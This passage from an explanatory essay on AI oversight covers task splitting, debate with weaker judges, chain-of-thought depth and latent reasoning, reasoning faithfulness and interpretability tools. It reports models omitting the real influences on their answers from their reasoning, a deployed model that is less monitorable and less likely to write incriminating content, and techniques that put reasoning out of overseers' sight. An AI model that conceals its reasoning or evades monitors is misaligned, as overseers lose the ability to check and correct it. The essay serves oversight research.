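Splitting clearly helped on both tests, even though the helpers were weaker than GPT-5. On OOLONG, code alone (the row without helpers) did worse than reading the whole text, probably because a program can search for keywords but can't judge what an entry means. Helpers could make that judgement one entry at a time. On OOLONG-Pairs, most of the improvement came from code. The tests contain only 50 and 20 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

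These tasks are easy to split for the same reason as finding the distances between grains of sand. Both require some judgement of meaning, but each entry can be categorized separately, and a program can do the counting and pairing.

Helpers made the results worse on some other tasks. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66.0 on questions about software projects using code alone, 56.0 with helpers, and 44.0 with three levels of helpers. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and helpers that wrote their own code made the same mistakes. This suggests only that this model wasn't good at splitting questions about software, not that such questions can't be split.

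A stricter version comes closer to the weak form of HCH. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate text for each subproblem, reads only that text while it works, and returns only the answer.

### Bad splits and lost information

Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps show whether a model fails because it split a task badly or because the task can't be split. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems whose subproblems depend on one another. GPT-5.2 tried to solve the problems in a single attempt, then by splitting them itself, and then by splitting them with hints about how. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

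| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole** | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| **Own split** | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| **Split with hints** | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The third row shows that tasks in mathematics and computer science can be split usefully, despite what the first two rows might suggest. With hints, the model drew up a graph of the subproblems, solved them one by one with helpers, and did better than when it worked on the whole problem. Before the hints, it could solve the subproblems but hadn't found them, much like the relay players who made progress once somebody had left them a self-contained job.

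There are two reasons for caution. The model that worked on the whole problem received no hints, and hints might have helped it too. The problems also consist of subproblems by design, so a good split was certain to exist.

Other results suggest that models can learn to split tasks better. Adding examples of earlier runs to GPT-5's instructions improved its performance on OOLONG, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 example runs from unrelated tasks, which raised its scores by a median of 28%. Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2018 that learning to split a task would be much easier than learning to do it, and these results support that hope. A poor result from a model that hasn't been trained to split tasks is therefore weak evidence against amplification.

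The evidence on dropped information is less clear. In one test, models had to answer questions using 1,000 documents, which were far too long to read at once. With GPT-5, a system that summarised the documents as it went along and answered from its summaries scored 70.5, while a system that could return to the original documents using code scored 88.0 without any helpers. Part of this gap may be because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries. With Qwen3-Coder, which didn't rely on GPT-5-nano, the scores were 38.0 and 46.0.

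Both gaps are consistent with summaries losing facts that mattered later, but the systems also differed in other ways. A better test would keep the split and the models the same and change only the length limit on replies. If longer replies closed the gap between splitting the task and doing it whole, the shorter replies had been leaving out information.

### Weaker judges of stronger models

An overseer also has to judge work by systems more capable than itself, and researchers can imitate this by having weaker models judge stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with debate and three other games. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. In this system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has a winning chance of

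1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

which is about 9% when *d* is 400.

Each debate had three rounds, and the judge then read the transcript. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. This suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile even if the debaters improve too. On the fourth set, the judge's ability made little difference.

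The size of the effect is less encouraging. Engels and colleagues estimate that when the debaters are 400 points stronger than the initial judge, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who picks a side at random. In the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in code, the estimates were between 9% and 14%.

These figures come from lines fitted to the results. They are already calculated for the best number of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, and the oversight works only if every one of these steps succeeds.

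If the judge does little better than guessing, we can't tell from that alone whether language was the problem. The debaters may have left out the decisive evidence, or the judge may have had everything it needed and failed to follow the argument. When the questions are about a text hidden from the judge, researchers could show the same judge the text after the debate. If it then did much better, that would suggest the transcript had left out something important. If it still failed, it more likely had trouble following the reasoning.

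AI judges are also an imperfect substitute for people. In the 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgements after a debate, but weaker AI models did not.

### Known procedures and judgement

The most impressive results come from tasks with a known procedure. The procedure specifies what each worker has to know, so a message can be short and still complete. In the Hanoi puzzle, each worker needs only the position of the discs, the previous move and two rules. Somebody had also already put the procedure into words, which is often the hardest part of making a skill explicit. These results show that models can carry out written instructions in small pieces, but it was already clear that these tasks could be expressed in language.

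Judgement is different because the importance of one detail often depends on the others. Suppose a family asks whether a eulogy is tactful. Workers who each read one sentence find nothing wrong, since every sentence is kind and accurate. But the speech mentions the dead man's first wife six times and his widow only once. Once someone has noticed this, it is easy to write a rule telling workers to count the mentions of each relative, but the next eulogy may be tactless for a different reason, such as a joke that would have been fine if the person had died at ninety.

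Judgement tasks are also harder to score. Anyone can check the final position of the discs, and OOLONG has an answer key. But if experts disagree about whether an economic policy is wise, researchers may not be able to tell whether splitting the question made the answer worse. So researchers tend to find it easiest to measure how much splitting worsens answers on tasks where the effect is likely to be small.

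## How much of a language model's reasoning passes through its written text

When copies of a model split a task, researchers can read every message that passes between them. A single copy also writes to itself, usually working through a hard question in a text called a chain of thought before it answers. If all of the model's reasoning had to go through this text, an overseer could follow it by reading the text. How much has to go through the text depends on how the model is built.

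### Why long calculations need written steps

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the vector for one token can take in information from the vectors for earlier tokens. The model uses the output of the top layer to pick the next token. Within one pass, information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

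Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives the model a list of swaps. The model could track the ball one swap at a time. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for a hundred swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

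Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much expressive power a transformer gains by writing depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| **None** | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes the cup puzzle |
| **About log *n*** | Little more, and nothing outside L, a class of problems that need very little memory |
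| **Proportional to *n*** | The cup puzzle, and any other problem that only requires tracking a fixed number of states |
| **Polynomial in *n*** | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof for the larger classes has the model simulate a Turing machine, writing one token per step, much as workers can run one by passing short messages. The hard part is letting the model look up what it last wrote at a given position on the machine's tape. The results assume a slightly idealised transformer, and the limits on what it can do without writing rest on standard conjectures. These limits also concern inputs of unlimited length. Thirty rounds of pairing are enough to combine a billion swaps, so the theorem doesn't show that a real model would fail on a list of ordinary length.

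The theorem does not require the tokens to be English, so the simulation works equally well if each token is a code that no person could read. Models usually write readable text because developers first train them to predict text written by people. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) warn in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the effect of this early training weakens if developers greatly scale up later training that rewards only correct answers.

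### How much can stay unwritten

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argued that a model must think out loud to do hard tasks, and called this a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the argument measurable by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform between two points that people can read. Each operation may combine at most two numbers. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums.

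For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20. If the model needs a longer chain than this, some of the intermediate results have to appear as tokens.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and find that no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have mostly lengthened reasoning by letting models write more. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if training has garbled it, because they want developers to be able to calculate depth before training starts. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning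 passes through the text, though people may not be able to understand it.

Depth also limits only how many steps a model can do in sequence, and the model can do an enormous number of operations in parallel. Many of the skills that people can't explain seem to work quickly and on a whole problem at once. A translator who hears that a phrase is wrong doesn't appear to go through thousands of steps, and a model may well make the same judgement in one pass without writing anything. A transformer's design forces long calculations into text, but people can already explain those fairly well, and the design does much less to expose the quick judgements that people find hardest to explain.

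### Passing back vectors instead of words

When a model writes a token, it discards most of the information in its final layer's vector. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 12,288. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called Coconut, which feeds the vector directly back into the first layer as the next input. Researchers call this latent reasoning. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words.

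Such a model is hard to train from questions and answers alone. Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the first step of each with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written steps were left. When they skipped this gradual schedule, the model did no better than one that answered immediately.

Latent reasoning removes the limit on how many operations a model can perform in a row without writing, because each vector the model feeds back adds another full pass. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could perform more than a million operations in a row if it fed back 100 vectors before writing a word.

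How much of this is hidden depends on whether anyone can read the vectors. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what it passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can. (Researchers have had some success in reading concepts out of a model's vectors.)

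### A search along many streets at once

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best example of what a vector can do that a word can't. The paper studies how to find a route through a network. Suppose a town has only one-way streets, which run from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and E to F. No street leads out of D, and none leads to G. A driver at A wants to know which of F and G she can reach.

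Give each place its own vector of length one, at right angles to all the others. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the model's "thought" after each step is the sum of the vectors for every place the driver could have reached by then, scaled to length one:

- at the start, **A**
- after one step, (**A** + **B** + **C**) / √3
- after two steps, (**A** + **B** + **C** + **D** + **E**) / √5
- after three steps, (**A** + **B** + **C** + **D** + **E** + **F**) / √6

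At each step, the model compares its current thought with the starting points of all the streets at once and, for each match, adds the place at the other end of the street. After the third step, it compares the thought with the two destinations, F and G. The overlap is 1/√6, or about 0.41, for F and zero for G, so the answer is F.

A model that writes down one place at a time has to choose between B and C at the first junction. If it chooses B, it reaches the dead end at D and has to go back.

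Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with as many vectors as there are streets on the shortest route between the two places farthest apart. The best known method for a transformer that writes words needs a number of tokens proportional to the square of the number of places. In a town with 1,000 places, none more than ten streets from any other, that means about ten vectors compared with roughly a million tokens. But Zhu and colleagues don't prove that so many tokens are necessary, so a shorter text might be enough.

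The comparison also overstates the vector's advantage. In the construction, a vector must have about as many numbers as there are words in the vocabulary, which includes a word for every place. So each "thought" is in effect a table with an entry for each place in town, while the writer gets one word at a time.

Every thought in this search can be translated exactly into English. After two steps, the thought is "She can reach A, B, C, D or E." The answer is also easy to check, because the model can write out the route from A through C and E to F, and anyone with a map can confirm the three streets. Searching in words may take far more computation than searching in vectors, so the example is evidence against efficiency, but not against expressibility or checkability.

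An overseer can accept this when the search ends in something short that she can verify, but her task is harder when it doesn't. For example, if a model weighs a thousand possible effects of a tax reform and concludes that the reform is wise on balance, no single line of reasoning through those effects shows that the model was right.

### Do trained models search like this?

Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles of this kind, known as ProsQA, in which the places are invented categories and the streets are statements such as "every dax is a wug". A two-layer model that reasoned with vectors solved almost all of them. Among models that reasoned in written steps, one with two layers solved about 75% and one with twelve layers solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The vectors also roughly matched the theory's prediction, overlapping much more with places the model could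 have reached than with other places.

Hao and colleagues' results are more mixed for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate answer** | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| **Written steps** | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| **Vectors** | 34.1 | 97.0 |
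| **Blank tokens, same training schedule** | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On ProsQA, vectors easily beat words, but so did blank tokens that carry no information from one step to the next. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the training schedule rather than the vectors. On school mathematics, the vectors did help, but words were still almost nine points better. One possible reason is that vectors lose precision over many steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes latent steps as good for exploring several paths but liable to accumulate noise, whereas a written number stays exact from one step to the next.

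Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the vectors to test whether they matter. In GPT-2 and three other models first trained on ordinary text, accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first step, so these models seem to have found it in a single pass and then copied it through the later steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concludes that Coconut's vectors act mainly as placeholders. Models trained from scratch did depend on the vectors. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 13.8%.

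Coconut's advantage over written steps may also be limited to weak models. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 scored 85.3% with written steps and 99.0% with Coconut. The largest model, with about fourteen times as many parameters, scored 98.3% and 100%.

So far, researchers have shown that vectors can outperform words on a puzzle designed to require search, in models far smaller than those in use today. This is weak evidence that language limits how well capable models reason. There is better evidence that reasoning in vectors saves computation. In Hao and colleagues' mathematics test, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, and a company with a large computing bill might accept somewhat worse answers to reduce it.

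### Whether the text gives the real reasons

A chain of thought is faithful if the steps in it are the ones that led the model to its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

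Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model trained to reason at length, mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact, so we shouldn't treat the 39% figure as a fixed trait of the model.

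Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nothing misleading has been planted in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue that it is shorter when the question is reversed. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but they were not entirely faithful.

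These failures resemble the stocking experiment, in which shoppers didn't mention the position that had influenced them. In both cases, the missing reason is easy to state in English, as in "I chose C because the professor did." Unfaithful text is therefore evidence against access to the reasons, but not evidence about whether language can express them.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too strict. A model's computation is spread over many numbers at once, so any account of it in sentences must leave something out. The paper distinguishes an incomplete text from an unfaithful one. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures, and models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger budget. The criticism is fair, but the distinction may not matter to an overseer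 if the text omits the factor that decided the answer.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more practical reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper treats the text as a scratchpad that a model uses when it has a lot to remember or plan, rather than as a story about its reasoning. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy a professor's answer. When METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work them out in writing, the steps almost always appeared in the text, as the theory of depth predicts. The text is therefore most reliable for long calculations and least reliable for simple influences such as flattery or prejudice.

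Reading the scratchpad seems to work better than asking for an explanation afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's chain of thought. This reliably changed the answers, so the models were using the text. An overseer who read the scratchpad would have seen the sentence, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed its influence in only 5.1% of cases when the inserted reason was extreme and 35.3% when it was plausible. Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, disclosed plausible reasons about 71% of the time. These results are discouraging for Christiano's plan of questioning an agent about its actions as a tax auditor would, at least if developers haven't trained the agent to answer honestly.

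### A deployed model that writes down less

A widely used product probably now includes a limited form of latent reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that part of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a looped transformer. Such a model runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Responding to earlier reports, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had restricted the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues note that he also put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

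If that is right, Astra is very different from a model that could run on vectors for a whole conversation. Looping a block of 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary stack of 120 layers. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and using more loops.

Astra's chain of thought is nevertheless less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI adds that its evidence about evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions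 less often than Sol overall.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why this happened. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. He could be right even if depth never increases, because a more capable model can solve harder problems in a single pass. METR's reassuring result applies to problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and there will be fewer of those as models improve.

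### Distillation and the missing steps

Amplification has some protection against unwritten reasoning. If copies of a model can exchange only text, anything one copy passes to another has to appear in a message. Each copy's subtask is small enough that little unwritten reasoning can happen between messages. Developers could also refuse to use models that exchange vectors.

Distillation removes much of this protection because the distilled agent no longer has to write out the steps. Hao and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale. In one version of their experiment, they removed the written steps one by one without replacing them. The model still got 95.5% right on ProsQA without writing out its reasoning. On school mathematics, it got 21.6% right, about half its accuracy with written steps.

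If larger models behave the same way, distillation will work well for reasoning that fits into a single pass, and overseers will no longer see that reasoning. The distilled agent will still have to write out longer reasoning, so developers will have a practical reason to let it.

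## Attempts to put a model's internal concepts into words

Overseers can record a distilled agent's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs, even when the agent writes out no reasoning. Working out what these numbers represent and explaining it to a person is much harder. Some researchers have found a concept inside a network and tried to teach it to people, and others have looked for words that describe such a concept.

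### Chess concepts missing from human games

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. A chess position's score for a concept is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by its weight.

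1. The researchers picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with inferior ones that it had also explored. They looked for a list of weights, most of them zero, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high as the others at every move. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the condition.
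3. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
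4. To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the study's filters. Some of the rejected concepts were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the low figure doesn't mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the teaching test would also have rejected a useful concept that was very hard to learn. The study can therefore show that some machine concepts are teachable, but not what share of them are.

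### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

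| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of six percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. However, if each concept counts as one observation, these figures imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

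It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Studying AlphaZero's play may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who routinely look for unusual ideas anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question, but the experiment had none. The experiment with student networks did include that comparison, and the networks learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

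### A concept learned but not stated

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a certain concept before the lesson and two afterwards. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that usually loses and works here only because Black's pawn has moved.

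This plan is easy to explain in English, but it is much harder to explain what it shares with another puzzle for the same concept, in which AlphaZero repositions its queen and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description also fits many other good chess plans. They warn that their explanation may not fully capture the concept, and say that their method doesn't produce a written description.

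The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero without anyone putting it into words. This is encouraging for communication between people and machines, but it doesn't show whether what they learned can be expressed in words. Researchers could test whether a written description is enough by giving other grandmasters only the description and checking whether they improve as much as those who studied the positions.

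Workers in an amplification tree could also pass on examples, since chess players can write any position and continuation as text. But the reader would still need to see the pattern in them. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts. A worker who barely knows how the pieces move would learn little from the same examples and couldn't judge whether a colleague had applied the concept correctly.

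### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for concepts that machines have and people lack, just as people usually name complicated ideas they share. It also proposes new words for machine concepts that seem familiar. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of "sentiment" its own label, to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept.

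The paper concedes that a long enough description in existing words may be possible for any concept, but argues that it would be too cumbersome to use. If English had no word for "house", speakers would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Despite the paper's title, this is mainly an argument about efficiency, and it doesn't show that any machine concept is impossible to describe in English.

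Another objection is that the problem may disappear, because models have become more humanlike as they have grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, and that nobody knows how to reason about why. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and model concepts. This seems plausible for games like chess, but less clear for a model trained mostly on human writing, since much of its ability may come from knowing more human concepts than any one person does.

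Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word doesn't by itself give people an understanding of the concept it names. The same is true of a pointer in meta-execution. People can learn the concept only if it is just beyond what they already know.

### How a model learns a new word

Researchers teach a language model a new word by adding a vector for it to the vocabulary. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. They then train only the new vector, until the word makes responses that show the concept more likely. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

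Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used this method to learn about a model's own standards. They asked Google's Gemma to score several of its responses to each question, and trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely" good responses in the new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely" version of the request produced effusive writing, and the "extremely not" version produced a refusal to give dangerous recipes. A person can learn something about Gemma's standards from these examples, but again someone has to work out how to describe them.

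In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Gemma on new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked it what the words meant. The 2,100 training examples for each concept included responses that showed the concept but never a definition. Even so, the model described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

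Such a description could be made up, so the researchers checked it by replacing the new word in the request with the description. If the description captures what the word does, the model should behave in much the same way. They tested one-word synonyms from Gemma and longer descriptions that another model, Gemini, compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. In the table, a score of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means it showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

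| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long answers** | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| **Short answers** | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| **One sentence only** | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| **Frequent use of "like"** | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| **Flattery** | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| **Refusal** | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| **Wrong answers** | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions show that Gemma could put most of these concepts into words, and that the poor results with synonyms were due to the method. The poor result for "like" may also be due to the method. The researchers suspect that Gemma used "like" often in its answers to the questionnaire, and that Gemini copied this habit without describing it.

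### Descriptions that work for the wrong reader

The long description for wrong answers scored higher than the word it was meant to explain, but it isn't a good definition. It is an instruction to reply with a random word, a string of random characters or an incomplete sentence. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the description passes the test. But a person who relied on it would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent, confident falsehood as an example of the concept.

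The synonyms raise a more serious problem, because some of them affect models in ways that people wouldn't expect. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut a Gemini model's median response from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had never been trained on the new word. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made its response more flattering.

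This matters because amplification's safety depends on people and machines reading a message the same way. A person who saw one copy of a model ask another for "a lack answer" would probably take it for a typing error. If the word were more ordinary, like "unrivaled", he might notice nothing odd. The test of substituting the description can't detect this problem because the reader in that test is a machine. A better test would ask people to predict the model's response from the description.

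People also already had words for the seven concepts. The closest the study came to a machine's own concept was an answer that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time when given a trained word. The word's vector therefore gave Gemma something that the five examples didn't. But Gemma's success in using the word doesn't show that anyone could define it, and overseers would most need definitions for concepts of this kind.

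### Scoring descriptions of features

Researchers also describe a network's parts one at a time. They call a part a feature if it seems to represent something, such as legal language or the name of a city. A feature can be a single neuron or a pattern across many neurons. Typically, a language model reads passages in which the feature is highly active and writes a short description of what they have in common. To score the description, another model uses it to predict how active the feature is at each word of a new text, and researchers compare the predictions with the actual activity.

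In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

A low score doesn't show that the network's concepts can't be put into words. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it may have no single meaning to describe. Researchers might get better descriptions by choosing units other than single neurons. GPT-4 may also have missed a pattern that a person, or a later model, would have found.

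A high score can also mislead. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, of which 990 are ordinary contracts and ten are threats disguised as legal advice. The description "legal contracts" fits 99% of them, but an overseer looking for threats needs to know about the other ten. Scores that average over ordinary text give little weight to rare cases, even though a dangerous plan might be one of them.

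### Models trained to read activations

An overseer with a question about a model would have to look through thousands of feature descriptions to find the relevant ones. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer such questions directly. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Researchers insert an activation vector from the model under study at each placeholder in the oracle's prompt. They then ask a question, and the oracle answers, both in English.

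Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could answer kinds of questions they weren't trained on. In tests that involved finding hidden properties of models, the oracles matched or outperformed the best existing methods. This suggests that activations contain a lot of information that a model can translate into English with little further training.

In a later, more critical paper, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that existing oracles are often vague or make things up. The team improved the training data and fed the oracle activations from more layers, among other changes. This made the oracles noticeably better to use but only marginally more capable.

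Bauer and colleagues also point out that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text that the other model was reading. Suppose a model reads most of a detective story, and researchers ask an oracle whom the model suspects. The oracle could recover the main events from the activations, infer that the butler did it, and give that answer. It might be right about the story even if the other model suspected the niece or hadn't considered the question. Like the manager's memo, the answer would be plausible but wouldn't reveal the model's actual reasoning.

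*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles share a problem found earlier in language models. A simple statistical model could predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct, but the confidence the language model expressed in writing was almost useless. An overseer therefore may not be able to avoid wrong answers by relying only on those the oracle says it is sure about. This is a failure to put something into words, but it is hardly a limit of language, since "I am probably wrong" is easy to say.

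An overseer also can't conclude much when an oracle fails to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can give the right answer about it, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the oracle may be unable to report deception. Developers can test for blind spots using concepts they know are present, but that doesn't help with a concept nobody has identified. Eliciting latent knowledge involves much the same difficulty.

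### Words a model is ready to write

Researchers can avoid training a second model by using the connection a language model already has between its activations and its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They wanted to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does.

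Let *m* be the vector in one of the model's middle layers and *f* the vector in its final layer, either at the same word or at a later one. The lens uses the quantity

*J* = average of ∂*f* / ∂*m*,

which measures how much each number in *f* changes if we slightly change each number in *m*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a new middle-layer vector by *J* gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final layer. The model's own procedure for choosing words then turns the result into a ranking of its whole vocabulary.

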